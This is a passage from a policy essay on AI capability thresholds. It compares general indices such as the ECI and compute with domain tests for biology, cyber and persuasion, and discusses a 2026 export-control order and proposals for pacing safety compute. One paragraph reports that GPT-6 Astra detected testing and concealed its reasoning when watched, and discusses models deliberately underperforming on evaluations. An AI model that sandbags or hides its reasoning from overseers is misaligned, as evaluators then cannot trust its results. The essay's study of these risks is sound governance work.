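On an index that rises in a roughly straight line, that means a slope twice as steep. Anthropic's slopes around the release of Mythos Preview, described in the section on hacking, were 1.86 to 4.28 times the earlier ones, depending on where the trend is split, so the general measure was close to the required doubling or above it. But the policy also requires a plausible link to automation, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have declared the threshold reached. A general index suits this threshold unusually well because the hazard is itself an acceleration in general progress.

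OpenAI organises its Preparedness Framework by domain, and the April 2025 version tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at the High level, which means the model could make existing routes to severe harm easier. At the Critical level, a model could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

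That version removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other rules, including restrictions on political campaigning. Google, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. The framework already had levels for cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The new level covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. A very persuasive model could therefore reach a formal threshold at Google but not at OpenAI or Anthropic. In the EU, OpenAI still has to assess manipulation because it has signed the Code of Practice.

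### Declared levels beside general scores

When a company declares that a model has reached one of these levels, we can compare the decision with a general score. OpenAI has made three such declarations that show how the two relate:

| Date | Model | Declared level | ECI | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | High in biology | GPT-5, released in August, is at 150 | Precaution |
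| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | About 156 | Precaution |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cyber | 167 | OpenAI judged that it had crossed the threshold |

The declared levels and the ECI both rise over time, so their agreement is weak evidence of a link between them. The table is more useful for showing that biology and cyber reached the same level at different scores. OpenAI treated biology as High at an ECI score of around 150 and cyber at a score about six points higher, so any single cut-off would have been too late for biology or too early for cyber.

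The precautionary declarations are poor evidence of when a model became dangerous. When OpenAI declared ChatGPT agent High in biology, it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, but couldn't rule it out. The score at such a declaration marks the point where the company became unsure, which depends partly on how good its tests are and how cautious it is. If a regulator took 156 as the score at which hacking becomes dangerous, that figure might be much too high or much too low. Even for Astra, OpenAI said in August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level, but didn't declare it until September.

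Anthropic's decisions show how much the wording of a threshold matters. The company introduced the safeguards for its first chemical and biological level with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, also as a precaution. In June 2026 it judged that Mythos 5 had not reached the second level, but the model's system card states that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. These statements can both be true because the second level requires a model to be able to replace one of a few hundred leading specialists, and a model can help a team a great deal without doing that.

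Anthropic had revised the definition of this level on 26 May, two weeks before it published the judgement, to match the threat better. The revision may well have been an improvement, but Anthropic wrote the definition, chose the evidence and made the decision. OpenAI's declarations are also its own judgements. An outsider who checks a general index against declared levels is therefore comparing it with the companies' judgements, not with an independent measure of danger.

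### The order against Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government restricted two models without announcing any general threshold. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for all customers late on 12 June.

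According to Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cyber tasks, such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, remained available.

The government had not published the order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Anthropic said the order cited national security authorities. The public explanation comes largely from the company, and the order may have had other grounds. Still, neither side is reported to have mentioned a compute figure or a benchmark score.

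Neither figure measures a model's safeguards, so neither could have revealed the problem. The only way to find this kind of weakness is to test the safeguards directly, and a model with a lower general score could have the same one.

The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it targeted people's use of a model, while these laws normally govern transfers of sensitive technology. The article also reports that developers and their customers were worried about how willing the government was to intervene. Developers can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, but they had no published standard for predicting an order like this one.

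The Commerce Department ended the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

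## Should policy track each dangerous domain separately?

The Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to cut off foreign users of Fable 5, according to SecureBio. A published rule would have given both sides more time to prepare, but someone would first have had to decide whether to set one threshold on a general indicator or a separate threshold for each dangerous domain.

### Why track domains separately?

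A general score doesn't show which safeguards a model needs. CSIS recommends aiming each safeguard at the barrier that AI is weakening. For hacking, that could mean restricting access to the most capable models and containing them securely during tests. For biology, it could mean checking who orders DNA and which sequences they ask for. Early access for defenders, which Anthropic arranged for Mythos, is more useful against hacking than against biological threats, because software companies can patch a flaw far faster than anyone can develop a vaccine against a new virus.

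The timing also differs between domains. OpenAI's first High-level precautions in biology and in cyber came six ECI points apart, or about five months of progress, so a single threshold could have been that far off for one of them. A model like Mythos, whose hacking skills are ahead of the trend, can widen the gap further. A DNA model like Evo 2 has no ECI score.

### Why keep a general trigger?

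The best argument for a general trigger is that somebody has to decide which models to test. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay from autumn 2024, points out that without a first filter, every new model would need expensive tests for dangerous capabilities, most of which would find nothing. A €200,000 bill for a full evaluation would be trivial for OpenAI but could put a small start-up out of business. The essay therefore proposes that regulators test every model above a compute threshold and restrict only those whose results justify it. Alternatives such as the number of users are known only after release, which may be too late.

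The Transformer essay assumed that new dangers would appear first in the models trained with the most compute. That assumption looks less safe now that GPT-5 has outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The essay anticipated this problem when OpenAI released its first reasoning model. It suggested also counting reinforcement learning or run-time compute, or adding a clause to cover any model as capable as those above the compute threshold. It called the clause "a bit of a fudge", but policymakers could use it with a benchmark index to cover models that a FLOP count misses.

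A FLOP count is also harder to dispute than a domain test. A developer and a regulator may disagree over how to count operations, but their totals probably won't differ by a factor of ten. With a virology score, they can argue about refusals, tools, prompts and whether the questions matter at all.

A general trigger may also catch dangers nobody has named yet. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes comparing models by log-perplexity, the loss described in the section on compute (lower is better). OpenAI saw major abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge once its models scored below 0.8, which had not been obvious beforehand. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for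 them.

In December 2026, American security agencies issued a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography, and large technology companies urged a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, takes this as a warning against assuming that AI will only do what is on some list, though the full facts weren't yet clear. Breaking encryption is a mathematical skill that a test of simulated network attacks could easily miss. But a general trigger would only have prompted a regulator to look more closely at a model, and finding the danger would still have required people with time for open-ended investigation.

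### What experts thought in 2024

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts from government, business, universities and civil society about many of these choices. They invited 379 people, and 166 took part, though not everyone answered every question. Respondents rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average |
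|---|---|
| Compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Different capabilities should have different thresholds | 1.06 |
| Compute thresholds should identify models for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

On the whole, the respondents favoured separate capability thresholds and gave weaker support to using compute as a first filter. They disagreed most about whether to have compute thresholds at all. Private-sector respondents averaged −0.17 on using compute to pick models for scrutiny, compared with 0.79 for everyone else. Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, but the difference was statistically significant.

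The survey didn't ask whether thresholds are a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that this omission may have made thresholds seem desirable. It also took place in September and October 2024, when reasoning models had just appeared, so the respondents might judge compute more harshly today.

### Weaknesses of domain tests

The same experts agreed that the limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set (1.21). One limit is that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so a law that named a particular virology test and pass mark could be outdated before a legislature amended it. The law could instead describe the ability and let a technical body replace the test. The body would have to run the old and new tests on the same models for a while to translate the old pass mark into a new one.

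If evaluators publish their test questions, developers can train on them, deliberately or not, and some questions may help an attacker. But keeping the questions private prevents outsiders from checking that the test measures anything useful. Letting a second accredited tester rerun a sample would help, though both testers might share the same blind spots.

Developers also have a stake in the results when they test their own models. The survey's respondents agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic itself said its framework had not produced a consensus on how much risk its models pose, particularly in biology.

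SecureBio proposes independent, standardised testing. The federal government would require an outside biological evaluation of any model it buys or deploys, and would give some protection from lawsuits to developers who submit their models and fix the problems found. Technical bodies would develop a common set of tests and run them under the same conditions, so that scores can be compared across models. Some companies already give outside testers access, but the companies often decide what gets tested and don't have to act on the findings.

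These proposals would make results much easier to compare, but they wouldn't cover every developer. A developer that sells nothing to the government could ignore the purchasing rule. Virginia is studying a scheme in which developers would volunteer for checks and earn a seal of approval, but the least careful developers are the least likely to volunteer. Legal protection could backfire if the tests are weak, because a developer might pass an easy test and then face fewer consequences for a dangerous model.

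A model might also underperform on purpose. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. They mainly worried that it might be behaving better because it was being tested, and its record hacking scores don't suggest that it hid its hacking ability. But a model that recognises a test could in principle hide an ability too. Evaluators can look for suspicious patterns of answers, or train the model further on the task to see whether its score jumps. A model could also underperform on general benchmarks, but it can't reduce its own FLOP count, so there is good reason to keep compute as part of the trigger.

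Even an honest, independent, unsaturated test may not measure uplift. A commenter on SecureBio's essay asked how testers would prove that a higher Bio Capabilities Index makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. The essay offers no method. CSIS proposes comparing what novices, experts, organisations and states can achieve with and without a model. That is the right comparison, but a trial like the one with 153 participants takes so long that newer models overtake the ones it tested. It would be more practical to run such trials every year or two to check whether quicker tests still track uplift.

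### A two-stage design

Regulators can use a general trigger to select models and domain tests to decide what their developers have to do. One version would have these steps:

1. A developer planning a run above 10²⁵ FLOP notifies the regulator and protects the model against theft during training.
2. Every finished model above 10²⁴ FLOP takes a cheap set of general tests. Those that score the equivalent of 140 or more on the ECI go on to domain tests, as does every model above 10²⁵.
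3. A model goes straight to the relevant domain test, whatever its size or score, if somebody trained it on data from viruses that infect humans, or specialised it in biology or hacking.
4. Each domain result leads only to duties in that domain.

The cut-off of 140 is ten points below the score at which OpenAI first took precautions in biology, a gap that roughly matches the warning margin calculated earlier for a correlation of 0.90. Frontier models passed it in late 2024, so the trigger would select many ordinary models. Quick automated tests could keep the cost down. Suppose 60 models a year reach the domain stage, a quick test costs €10,000, and 15 models go on to a full evaluation at €200,000 each. The total is €3.6 million, compared with €12 million for evaluating all 60 in full.

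The regulator would need to run the general tests itself or pay someone else to, because it can't rely on public scores for smaller models. Epoch AI says in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it prioritizes frontier models and that its coverage of smaller ones is "spottier".

Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train a model called Elm and plans to publish the weights. The developer doesn't have to notify anyone before training. The finished model scores the equivalent of 151 on the general tests, so it goes on to the domain tests.

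Elm does badly in biology because its developer filtered the training data, so the rule requires no biological safeguards. In cyber, it completes a simulated network attack in six of ten attempts. The rule imposes duties at five or more, so the developer must keep the weights private, guard them against theft and give defenders early access. In persuasion, conversations with Elm shift people's views by 12 points. The regulator only records this result, because there is no agreed danger level.

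A compute threshold of 10²⁵ would have missed Elm, and a general score alone would have put the same restrictions on its biology as on its hacking. But the design could still fail at several points:

- Elm's developer could have used it internally for weeks before the tests. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test, before any release.
- Ten attempts leave a lot to chance. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would succeed four times or fewer in 38% of such tests, and so escape the duties.
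- If Elm had escaped them and its developer had published the weights, anybody could have trained it on virology. The rule for specialised models would apply to that person too, but somebody planning an attack wouldn't report the new model.
- Elm could have a dangerous skill that none of the three tests covers.

Publishing a model's weights can't be undone, so mistakes about open models are especially serious. In a controlled test, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open model some months behind the frontier, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It derived them from patches that hadn't yet reached users. A policy trigger that applied only to the most capable models would not have covered it.

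### Tying safety spending to ECI points

Some proposals use a general index to pace AI development as a whole, which is a more suitable use. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, LessWrong user ptd (2026) calls for companies to commit now to devoting a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 points on the ECI. The 25% figure is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs.

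The figure of 205 depends on a conversion from ECI points into danger. Since five points once matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, ptd assumes that they also double the danger. The post compares the damage from Chernobyl, about $700 billion, with $3–6 billion from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which it considers arguably the most damaging AI attack so far. The strongest public model at the time was GPT-6 Astra, which the post puts at 169. The numbers then work out as follows:

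700 / 6 ≈ 117 and 700 / 3 ≈ 233, or 6.9 to 7.9 doublings

169 + 5 × 6.9 ≈ 203 and 169 + 5 × 7.9 ≈ 208

The post calls the conversion "heavily simplified and inaccurate", and the result depends heavily on it. The threshold would be about 191 if danger doubled every three points and about 241 if it doubled every ten, and at its current pace the frontier would reach the higher threshold more than three years after the lower one. A model that can work on tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, and the attackers may not have used the strongest model available. Epoch AI's method for calculating the index also doesn't relate points to damage.

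For pacing, though, a rough threshold may be good enough. The main purpose is to get companies to agree on something concrete, and ptd admits that a 25% safety share at a score of 205 is far too little. The record in November was 174, so at 14 points a year the commitment wouldn't start until early 2029, and an error of two points would move that date by less than two months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests imposing a similar safety share much sooner, together with a rule that perhaps 70% of compute must go to serving outside users.

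Giving safety research more compute doesn't necessarily slow AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. If the extra safety compute comes from the customers' share, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. In one scenario, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, nearly as much as the best tested rule that also reduces capability research. Those percentages depend on assumptions about how well safety research works, which nobody can check yet.

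A company could also relabel ordinary research as safety work. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore propose counting doubtful cases as capability research. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that almost any pacing rule needs outside auditors to verify how companies use their compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) would use such audits to directly cap the share of compute that goes to capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay runaway AI-driven progress by a year.

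Companies could also use Pachocki's log-perplexity as a general measure for pacing, by agreeing not to go below some value until they can monitor their models better. It would miss improvements made after pretraining. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that among open reasoning models with the same perplexity, ECI scores still rise about half as fast as the open frontier (95% interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov isn't sure about, a limit on perplexity could at best roughly halve the pace of progress. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that the figures may be hard to compare between companies that use different training data and tokenizers.

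Even for pacing, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, would set thresholds for one danger, the automation of AI research, rather than use a general measure. They would encourage companies to shift resources only if a model crosses one of these thresholds. That makes sense if automated research is the main reason to slow down, but an index like the ECI is more suitable if the worry is that progress in general is outrunning safety work. Neither the ECI nor perplexity shows whether a model needs a virology filter.

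### Who should measure, and how often?

The experts in the 2024 survey preferred accredited third parties (1.28) to government bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79) for checking whether models exceed thresholds. They strongly opposed letting companies alone set the thresholds (−1.43). It would be sensible for a public body to set the thresholds with outside advice, and for accredited testers to run the tests with access to model versions without safeguards.

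In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, six people from one of them, Apollo Research, will work inside the company for four months. They can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential evidence. The first assessments focus on how models behave during training and internal use, so they don't replace biology or cyber tests.

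Government oversight also needs some independence. In *AI #179 Part 2*, Mowshowitz gives a preliminary reading of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress. He says it would put enforcement under a political appointee in the Commerce Department, leave out the department's own testing centre, CAISI, and permanently override state laws. On that reading, nobody else could enforce the law if the appointee did not want to.

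Tests should be more frequent in domains where abilities change quickly. At the pace AISI estimated, cyber horizons grow almost sixfold between annual tests but only about 1.6-fold between quarterly ones, so quarterly tests would be much more useful. Biology tests could be less frequent unless scores start rising faster, and persuasion experiments even less frequent because each one needs thousands of people. Any major new version should be tested before release, and a new tool or further training in a dangerous domain should also prompt a retest.

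If a model below the general trigger turns out to be dangerous, the regulator should lower the trigger, or add a new entry route if the model was a specialist. Raising the trigger should require much more evidence. As with the miss rate discussed earlier, 59 harmless models in a row just above the trigger would show only that fewer than 5% of such models are dangerous, and showing that fewer than 1% are would take 299. Even these sample sizes are too low, because many models are closely related and don't count as independent tests.

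Domain thresholds should change in response to uplift trials, real incidents and changes in society's defences. A better vaccine programme might justify a higher threshold in biology. Competition is a poor reason to relax a threshold, although OpenAI's framework allows the company to loosen its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A threshold should also stay fixed while testers are deciding whether a model has crossed it.
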